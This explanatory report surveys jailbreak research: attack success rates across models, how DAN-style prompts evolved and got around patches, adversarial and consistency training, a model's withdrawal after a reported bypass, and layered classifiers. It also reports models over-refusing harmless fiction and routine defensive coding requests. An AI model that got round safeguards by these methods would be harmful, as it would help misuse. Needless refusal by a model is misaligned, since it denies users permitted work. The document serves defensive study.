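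### Three Claude models under the same attacks

Franco's attackers had less access, since they could only send prompts to Anthropic's models and read the replies, as any customer can. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in 55 categories, from insults and unsound financial advice to malware and child exploitation. An open model without refusal training wrote the attacks.

The static attacks used encodings, split-up text, stock role-play and similar disguises. In the persuasive attacks, the attacking model reworded each request once to make it sound legitimate. The strongest method was a *tree search*. For up to three rounds, it tried several rewordings, dropped the weakest and revised the rest based on the target model's replies.

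| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The static disguises almost always failed in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two models. Each request went through six disguises, and each disguised version counted as a separate attempt. Even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 involved different requests, the rate per request would still be only about 1%. The last row combines results from the only attacks that all three models faced, with 15,652 attempts on each model.

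Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least robust to those attacks when at least three of the five judges had to agree. When one or two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse. Fable 5 was the most robust however many judges had to agree.

A bigger problem is that Franco changed the attacking model between rounds. One version of the open model Qwen attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer, slightly smaller version attacked Fable 5.1. If the newer version writes better attacks, Fable 5.1 will look less robust than it is. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both methods by similar amounts, but the rate rose about eighteenfold for persuasion and less than twofold for tree search. That argument isn't conclusive, because a better writer might help persuasion more. A single rewording depends entirely on how well the attacker writes,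 while a tree search can recover from a poor start. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much the switch affected the results.

The models also had different weaknesses. The success rate for requests about psychological manipulation was 45.6% on Fable 5.1, the highest for any category. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, which both Fable models almost always resisted, and Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, at 21.7%. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, although the newer model was weaker overall. A business that relies on the previous version's test results could therefore overestimate or underestimate the new version's robustness.

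### Refusing often and resisting well

An empty reply can't be harmful, and the three models differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of the persuasive and tree-search attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4%, and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Franco recalculated the success rates using only the attempts that got a reply.

| Success rate among replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
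|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search disappears, but its advantage against persuasion remains. Franco concludes that Fable 5 resisted tree search largely by declining to engage, and that Fable 5.1 really is worse at resisting persuasion.

The first conclusion needs some care because a model that declines half the prompts probably declines the more suspicious half, so the replies being compared answer different sets of prompts. For an attacker, an empty reply is a failure whatever caused it. The cause matters more to everyone else, because a model that often declines to engage may do the same to harmless users. The study did not test harmless requests, so it doesn't show how much Fable 5's caution affects those users.

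Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests on the same subjects, with more weight on refusals. A model that refused everything would do badly on the second measure.

### How much more persistence buys

Extra rounds of tree search added little. Against both Fable models, just over half of the successful searches succeeded in the first round, and by the third round there were few new successes. (Franco's counts by round don't quite match the study's final totals, apparently because some date from the earlier judging panel.)

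The results for Fable 5 are more evidence that attempts are not independent. The first round succeeded on 247 of the 7,826 requests, or 3.2%. Three independent rounds at that rate would have succeeded on about 717 requests, but the actual total was 477. The total fell short even though the attacker adapted between rounds, which suggests that the remaining requests were much harder.

These results apply only to this attacker, a fairly small open model with a fixed method. They don't show what would happen if a person changed strategy after three failures. Franco's conclusion that even the best models are "reliably breakable" is fair if it means that an automated attacker can find some harmful answers with little effort. But the attacker failed on more than nine requests in ten, so a user who wants one particular answer may never get it.

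### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For its leaderboard, launched in July 2026, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. All the attacks were static.

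The requests covered five threat domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only with those that worked on at least half. An attack counted as universal if it eventually succeeded on at least 75% of all the requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
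|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost estimates come from the random attacks. If a share q of them are universal, an attacker has to try 1/q on average to find one, which is about 16 for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives a rough price, although the researchers also correct for near-identical attacks. The last two prices are lower bounds because finding no universal attacks in 1,000 doesn't prove that none exist. A true share of 0.3% would produce that result about one time in 20.

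These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the work of building it, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would really pay. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which accompanied the launch, every weakness the tests exposed belongs to a class of attack that other developers already know how to defend against. A random search can also understate how vulnerable a model is. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

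The judge's errors probably make the weaker models look better than they are. It missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so an attack that worked every time would score only about 76% on average, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology it missed 33%, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, down from ten for Grok 4.3 among the expert attacks. Grok's defences may well have improved, but a biology jailbreak had to be unusually easy for the judge to recognise to count.

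Fable 5's perfect result here is consistent with Franco's 5.02% for tree search. Franco let the attacker adapt and counted single successes across many kinds of harm, while FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked repeatedly on some of the most heavily guarded subjects. Someone who needs answers to dozens of related questions about a weapon depends on an attack that works repeatedly, but one harmful answer may be enough for someone who wants a phishing email.

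### Results from late 2026

In November 2026, FAR.AI researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests asked directly and with up to 99.4% under a single fixed attack. Fixed attacks therefore still work on some recent models, though they may have stopped working on the best-defended ones. The gap also shows that a model's response to plain requests is a poor guide to its response to an attack.

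Gray Swan publishes the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. An attempt can be a single prompt or a longer conversation. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts at 1.4% each would have a slightly better than even chance of breaking the safeguards at least once. Attempts are not independent, so the true chance may be much lower for a typical attacker and higher for a skilled one.

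In the November contest, where people could adapt to each model, the break rate per message ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A low rate is less reassuring in a contest than in an ordinary test because a contestant can send hundreds of messages.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests in which the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates matters for Congress, had testers pose as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots refused at first but later gave the testers information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to give a success rate, but they show that people can still get past these safeguards without an automated search.

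### What the attacker gets

A successful bypass may still produce a poor answer. Some jailbreaks make the model decode a disguised request or write in a strange form that a filter won't recognise, and this extra work can interfere with its reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues measure the resulting loss in answer quality, which they call the jailbreak tax.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. By the earlier formula, the taxes were 56% and 34%. But the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and 49% under the second.

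Errors matter most when every part of an answer has to be right. Suppose the ginger biscuit recipe has ten quantities and the biscuits fail if any of them is wrong. If the assistant gets each quantity right 95% of the time, independently, the whole recipe is correct about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the accuracy for each quantity to 80%, that falls to about 11%. The customer may not be able to tell a good recipe from a bad one without baking it.

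Developers can't rely on this loss of accuracy, because attackers can choose the jailbreaks that reduce accuracy the least. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research which found that the loss disappears as models become more capable. Their own leaderboard scores answers on whether they are specific, relevant and detailed, but not on whether they are correct. Most attack success rates don't measure correctness either.

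A severity scale can account for how useful the answer is. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a scale with criteria much like those in Anthropic's draft (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). On such a scale, a jailbreak that reliably gets the wrong recipe would rank below one that occasionally gets the right one.

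## What happens when developers patch and users try again?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can patch it, but users who still want the answer can look for another. How much the patch helps depends on which other jailbreaks it stops.

### One round

Suppose a customer gets the ginger biscuit recipe out of Quillby's assistant by asking for it as part of a story. The bakery might never find out, or it might learn of the trick from the customer, from someone it pays to attack the assistant, or from its own monitoring of conversations.

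If it does, staff confirm that the trick works, then try it on the other 39 recipes to see whether the jailbreak is narrow or universal. Next, a language model writes several hundred variants with different stories and recipes, because a single example would teach the system little beyond that example. Staff add the variants to the training data for the assistant or its classifier, along with harmless requests for stories.

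Before releasing the patch, developers need to test that new attacks of the same kind fail, that old jailbreaks still fail, and that the model still answers harmless requests, such as one for a bedtime story about a baker. The last test matters because a patch can make a model refuse many more harmless requests, as happened when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests.

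The patch then goes live, and customers who want a recipe try again. They have an advantage over the bakery because they find out at once whether an attempt has failed, while the bakery may not find out for months that one has succeeded.

### The first year of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people were soon sharing ways around its refusals. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets up to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which the researchers grouped by similar wording into 131 families.

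The earliest large family of jailbreak prompts asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. It appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023 and spread to other forums within about a month. New versions stopped appearing in October, possibly because OpenAI's patches had stopped them from working. By then users had moved on to more elaborate prompts, which combined role-play with false claims of special access and demands that the model answer every question. These averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN family.

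Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released updated models. This fits the idea that users added material to get past each update, although the timing alone can't prove it.

People kept posting versions of the 11 largest families of jailbreak prompts for between 68 and 280 days, with a median of 224, though these figures don't measure how long the prompts worked. Most families were much smaller and faded after about six weeks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

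Some users tried to delay patches by hiding their prompts from developers. Members of one Discord group asked others to keep its prompts off public sites, and 142 days passed before the prompts reached Reddit. A developer that watched only public forums would have started work on a patch nearly five months late.

Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families of jailbreak prompts and tested them on 390 questions that OpenAI's policy ruled out. On a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. These figures overstate the danger because some of the questions were requests for legal opinions or help with political lobbying, which models often gave without any jailbreak.

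On 6 November 2023, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, and the success rates of 39 of the 55 prompts dropped below 10%. OpenAI had evidently added some protection, though it did not say what. The researchers then took the most effective prompts, which still worked 47.7% of the time, and changed a few of their words.

| Words changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
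| 5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% |

The new protection seems to have depended heavily on the exact wording of prompts already in circulation. It is useful against a user who copies a prompt from a website, but it probably delayed each of the 28 persistent authors only briefly.

### How far a patch reaches

A patch can cover more than this if the developer trains on good variants of the attack. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, Peng and colleagues got their best results by retraining a classifier that reads each prompt.

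The researchers used six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, nested scenarios and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. For each strategy, they started with one successful example, and a language model wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at a range of harmful requests. They trained the classifier on these imitations and on ordinary harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before.

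Averaged over three models, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions. An attack that had worked half the time would therefore work about 0.2% of the time if unaltered and 3.2% if altered.

The imitations account for much of this. About 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets when the researchers trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when they added 1,000 imitations per strategy. Using a stronger model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently.

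However, the altered attacks were still variants of attacks the classifier had seen. For example, one swapped a cipher for a different code, and another encoded each message of a gradual conversation. The experiment shows that a patch can cover variants of a known jailbreak, but not whether it would cover a new, seventh strategy.

It also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after it happened. Peng and colleagues point out that patching protects best when misuse takes many exchanges, because the developer has time to respond before much harm occurs. A patch comes too late if a single answer can do serious harm.

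Developers can patch a defence during an attack. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) put a small model in front of the main one to rewrite every prompt. The small model first learns to turn disguised harmful requests back into plain ones, which the main model is more likely to refuse. Whenever the main model refuses a prompt, the system treats that prompt as harmful and uses it to train the rewriter further. So when someone keeps making small changes to a refused prompt, the defence learns from each refused attempt.

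Against one automated attack, a safety classifier's score for harmful answers fell from 0.67 with no defence to 0.40 with a fixed rewriter and 0.23 with one that kept learning. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. One weakness is that only refusals trigger learning, so the system doesn't learn from a jailbreak that works first time, and it counts a harmless question refused by mistake as an attack. Kaneko and colleagues mix in earlier harmless and harmful examples, which should limit the damage from such mistakes.

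### Training against an opponent

A developer can look for jailbreaks before users find them by training a second model to attack the first, patching whatever the attacker finds, and repeating. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of this with a 14-billion-weight attacker and Llama-3.1-8B as the defender.

The attacker received no examples of jailbreaks. It had to discover them through reinforcement learning, with the reward

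reward = b × i, where b = (1 − r) × (s + c) / 2.

Here r is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 if it answers. The scores s and c measure how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1, and the factor i measures how far the answer fulfils the original harmful request.

The researchers multiplied b and i to stop the attacker from cheating. Suppose an attacker meant to extract the ginger biscuit recipe asks about Quillby's opening hours instead. It gets a full and convincing answer, so b = 1, but i = 0. A clumsy jailbreak that extracts part of the recipe might have b = 0.4 and i = 0.5. If the reward were the average of the two, the question about opening hours would earn 0.5 and the jailbreak only 0.45. With multiplication, the question earns 0 and the jailbreak earns 0.2.

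The defender received a reward of 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with more if the refusal gave reasons and offered something constructive. At first it complied with the successful disguised prompts nearly every time, so there were few refusals to reward, but this stage still raised refusals of those prompts from 0% to 48%. The researchers then sampled more answers and used the best refusals for supervised fine-tuning, along with refusals of plain requests and answers to harmless ones.

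For comparison, they put another copy of Llama through the same training but used jailbreaks from only one kind of attack, PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising a prompt in response to refusals. They then tested both models on five kinds of attack that neither had seen in training. The table gives StrongREJECT scores averaged over two sets of 100 harmful requests. A score of 0 means that every attack failed.

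| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR only | CHASE, one round | CHASE, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Tree search | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Genetic search | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Persuasion | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Translation into rare languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Training on PAIR protected very well against PAIR but hardly at all against persuasion. A developer who patched and tested only that one attack would think the problem nearly solved. CHASE gave less protection against PAIR in the first round but much more against three of the other four attacks, presumably because its attacker had found a wider range of ways to disguise requests.

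The later rounds helped too. The mean score fell 43.2% from the original model's after one round, 66.1% after two and 76.0% after three. Each round removed a smaller share of the remaining score than the last (43%, 40% and 29%). However, both kinds of training made the model slightly worse at resisting translation. This is a small example of fixing one weakness and worsening another, though translation scores were low throughout.

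The results look less encouraging when the attacker adapts too. In each round, Markasserithodi and colleagues retrained the attacker against the latest defender. It scored 0.47 against the original model, 0.24 after one round of hardening and 0.22 after two, so the second round made little difference to an attacker that had adapted to it. The share of its attempts that got some kind of answer rose from 51% to 76%, although the answers became much vaguer.

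The hardened model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests set in fiction. After one round it refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it complied with only 44.4% of 250 harmless requests written to sound dangerous, and with 8% of those set in games or stories. Its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals on the grounds that most jailbreaks shared online use pretence. A bank might accept these refusals, but they would make the model a poor choice for a service that novelists use.

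*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model against an attacker that kept learning improved robustness by 17.33% more than training against a fixed one. Attackers trained against an unchanging defender tended to settle on a few similar attacks, while those trained against a changing one kept their attacks more varied.

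### The same response to a plain and a disguised request

Models usually refuse harmful requests when users state them plainly. *Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it already responds to the plain one. The model's own response to the plain request is the training target, so nobody has to write a refusal. Two papers from May 2026 tested versions of this idea against attackers newly trained on each defended model, which is a much harder test than a fixed list of jailbreaks.

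The simplest version copies the output. The model answers the plain request, and training makes it more likely to give the same answer to the disguised one. For a reasoning model, that answer can include thousands of tokens of reasoning. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared this with a version that copies the model's internal activity just before it starts to answer. The second version reduces

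loss = Σ ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖².

Here h is the internal activity of the model being trained when it reads the disguised request, and h₀ is the activity of a frozen copy when it reads the plain one. The sum covers every layer at the tokens that end both prompts. There are usually about six of these tokens, and they mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. If the activity there matches, the model should then treat the two requests alike.

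Training used about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests, plus 100 harmless instructions to preserve ordinary behaviour. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model with 7 billion weights against each defended model. The attacker made 40 attempts at each harmful request. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Output copied | Internal activity copied |
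|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |

Copying internal activity also seems to produce refusals that depend on more than their first few words. Shah and colleagues took reasoning that had led an undefended model to comply and inserted it into the defended models. Those trained on internal activity still refused at least 98% of the time. Most of those trained on outputs continued from the inserted reasoning and complied.

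The second paper, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, blames the weakness of output copying on its fixed examples. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead let the model write its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy that sees only the plain request then scores that answer token by token. The penalty for each token y_t is

δ_t = log π(y_t | disguised request, answer so far) − log π₀(y_t | plain request, answer so far),

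where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. Suppose Quillby's assistant, asked for the recipe in a story, has a 60% chance of opening with an agreeable word. If the frozen copy, asked plainly, would use that word only 0.1% of the time, the penalty is log 600, or about 6.4. If the assistant opens with a refusal that the copy would also have given, the penalty is close to zero. The model gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes, which change as training goes on.

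With the defence in place, a freshly trained attacker succeeded on 0% of 83 held-out requests against Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, and on 1.2% against Qwen3-8B. Without it, the attacker succeeded on 94% to 100%. The advantage over output copying, the older method, is less certain because the paper gives conflicting figures for that method. In the detailed table, the attacker's success rates on the three models are 16.9%, 12.0% and 0%, which average 9.6%, but the average given in the main text is 5%.

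These are some of the best results for any defence that changes only the model, but there are several reasons for caution.

The two papers are not independent, because Shah and Angell worked on both and the attackers are nearly identical. Those attackers are also fairly weak. On Qwen3-1.7B with output copying, a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded on 51% of requests with one prompt each, while the trained attacker succeeded on 36% with 40 attempts, so it had not found the model's limits. Nasr and colleagues showed with 12 earlier defences that near-zero attack success rates often rise when a determined attacker has more resources.

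The attackers also started from the same kind of jailbreak that the defences were trained on. Both papers built their training pairs mainly from PAIR prompts and gave the attacker PAIR prompts as its first examples. In *CHASE*, training on PAIR gave good protection against PAIR and little against anything else. Consistency training may generalise better, but showing this would require attackers that start from something quite different, such as ciphers or long conversations.

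Finally, copying internal activity improved robustness but lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by between 2.7 and 7.9 percentage points. Han and colleagues' claim of "minimal" loss of ability is roughly fair for GPT-OSS-20B on science and mathematics. But Qwen3-8B fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on a set of hard science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% in mathematics, drops too large for developers to accept in a routine patch.

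### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a single reported bypass took one of the world's most capable models offline for more than two weeks. Most public information about the episode comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in how it looked.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

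Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report, and on Friday 12 June it applied export controls to both models. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

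Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and others, and gave the same tasks to less capable models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. By Anthropic's account, the bypass was real, but it unlocked routine defensive work that Fable 5 had been blocking as a precaution, as part of what Anthropic calls the safety margin.

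Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. When an attempt does get through, the company expects the answer to be too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

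The 99% figure covers "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". This is like retesting a 2023 prompt word for word, so the figure doesn't measure how well variants work. Anthropic may well have tested variants too, but it has not published any results for them.

Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities. A user stopped by the patch might therefore get much the same help from the fallback. That is acceptable if the help was already harmless, as Anthropic argues, but it would make little sense as a response to a dangerous leak.

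The strongest part of Anthropic's case is the finding that weaker models could match what Amazon got out of Fable 5, and outsiders with access to the report could check it. But the finding doesn't rule out that someone could have used the technique to get more. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Fable 5's unique abilities, and that no one had found a universal jailbreak of the model by 30 June.

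### Grading a jailbreak before reacting to it

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic reached this conclusion itself and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale's four criteria cover what a jailbreak gives an attacker (*capability gain* and *breadth*) and how soon that could become a real attack (*ease of weaponisation* and *discoverability*).

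By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would do badly on the first criterion, since many available models could do the same work. If everyone had accepted such a scale in early June, people might have asked before the order, rather than after it, what weaker models could do.

The scale is also meant to set the speed of the response. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. It is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it has opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

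Ferreira compares the Frontier Model Forum's similar scale, from November 2026, to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The comparison is useful, but a flaw's basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself, whereas a jailbreak's capability gain shrinks as other tools improve, so its grade would need a date.

Grading also depends on someone reading the report. On 5 December 2026 the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr (2026) published a complaint from a security researcher. In July, the researcher and collaborators at the CERT division of the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, had described several ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots. The researcher alleges that one of these jailbreaks still works and that Anthropic does not answer emails about it. This is only the researcher's account. A company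 might reasonably leave a trivial jailbreak unpatched, but under a shared scale it could at least give that as its reason.

### Do the rounds add up?

A patch can be worth making even if other jailbreaks remain. Suppose one in 16 of the attacks a user might try works. A patch that stops nine tenths of those would raise the average number of attempts needed from 16 to 160, and a second, equally effective patch would raise it to 1,600. The *CHASE* results suggest that each real round of patching helps less than the one before, but the effort an attacker needs can still keep rising.

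The record since 2023 broadly fits this picture. Prompts copied from forums usually worked on an early GPT-3.5, whereas the standard disguises in Franco's 2026 tests almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and patches account for only part of the change, since developers also improved training and added classifiers. Davies's team could still break every leading model it tested, but doing so took more effort.

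However, newer models do not always resist rephrasing better than older ones. GPT-4o resisted past-tense requests less well than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Fable 5.1 may be weaker than Fable 5 against persuasive rewording.

A patched jailbreak can work again on a new model because refusal training applies to one set of weights, and a model with new weights has to learn the same refusals again. The new model may also have abilities that no earlier patch had to cover. Developers can catch old weaknesses that return by saving every known jailbreak and running them all against each new version, but this can't catch weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

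A patch at one company also doesn't protect the users of another company's model. FAR.AI's tests found some leading models far cheaper to jailbreak than others. To narrow the gap, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that at least one leading developer already uses. Until developers with weaker defences adopt something like it, users have little reason to attack the best-defended model if a less protected one can also help them. The extra cost of jailbreaking the best-defended model matters when no other model is capable enough to help.

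## What do classifiers and other added layers contribute?

The best-defended models combine refusal training with other safeguards. If a user finds a wording that the model would answer, another safeguard may still stop the request or the response.

### The layers a request can meet

Suppose Quillby's gives its assistant every common protection. When a customer types a question, an *input classifier* checks it first and may block it. If it doesn't, the assistant may still decline because of its refusal training. While the assistant writes an answer, an *output classifier* checks the text and can cut it off, and a detector on the assistant's internal activity can also raise an alarm. Days later, staff reviewing stored conversations may notice that one account asks almost only about ginger. The bakery could also keep a less restricted version for people whose identity it has checked, such as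 its own bakers.

These layers use different information. Refusal training and classifiers usually rely on only the current conversation, while a later review can compare many conversations. An account check provides information about who is asking, which can matter a great deal because a security engineer and a criminal may send the same request.

### Why it matters whether layers fail together

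Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that an attack which passes the first layer has a 50% chance at each of the others. The share becomes

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If each later layer instead misses half of the attacks that got past the earlier ones, 2.5% get through, which is 25 times as many. Each layer could still miss only 10% when tested alone. The second layer, for instance, would do so if it caught about 94% of the attacks that the first one catches. In the worst case, all three layers miss the same attacks, so 10% get through and two of the layers contribute nothing.

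Two classifiers built from the same model and trained on the same examples probably miss many of the same attacks. They are more likely to fail on different attacks if one reads the question and the other reads the answer. A customer can freely disguise a question about the ginger biscuit, but an answer is only useful if the customer can understand it.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

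*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks. It starts from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Quillby's list might permit general baking advice and questions about allergens, and forbid questions about the quantities in its secret recipes. Without the permitted list, a classifier would tend to block anything on the subject.

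A language model trained only to be helpful then writes requests and answers in every category. Software produces variations of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. The researchers train the classifiers on all these examples and a large pool of harmless text. When a new danger comes up, they can add a category to the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

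The output classifier has to act before the answer is complete, because users see the text as the model writes it. At each token it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. During training, the estimate at token t is

p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max σ(z_τ), with the maximum over all tokens τ up to t.

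Here z_t is the classifier's raw score at token t, σ turns a score into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At the start of training, every token contributes to learning separately, which keeps training stable. By the end, a single false alarm counts against the classifier for the rest of the answer. This matches real use, where the system can't undo a decision to stop.

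### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of this system that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic considered a jailbreak universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten questions.

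None of the 113 reports did so. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions. The most successful participant had answers to six across all their reports.

However, requiring all ten answers is a demanding definition of "universal". Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, and would have counted as universal if the definition had required only most of the questions. Sharma and colleagues reply that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or obtained very long answers that gained points through length. The prototype was also too strict for public use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic later acknowledged that one universal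 jailbreak of its first-generation classifiers was found in a bug bounty.

The researchers traced another report, which had looked like a universal jailbreak, to a software error. The output classifier had worked, but the system had been releasing up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

To see what each layer added, the researchers took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and ran them against different combinations of safeguards.

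| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
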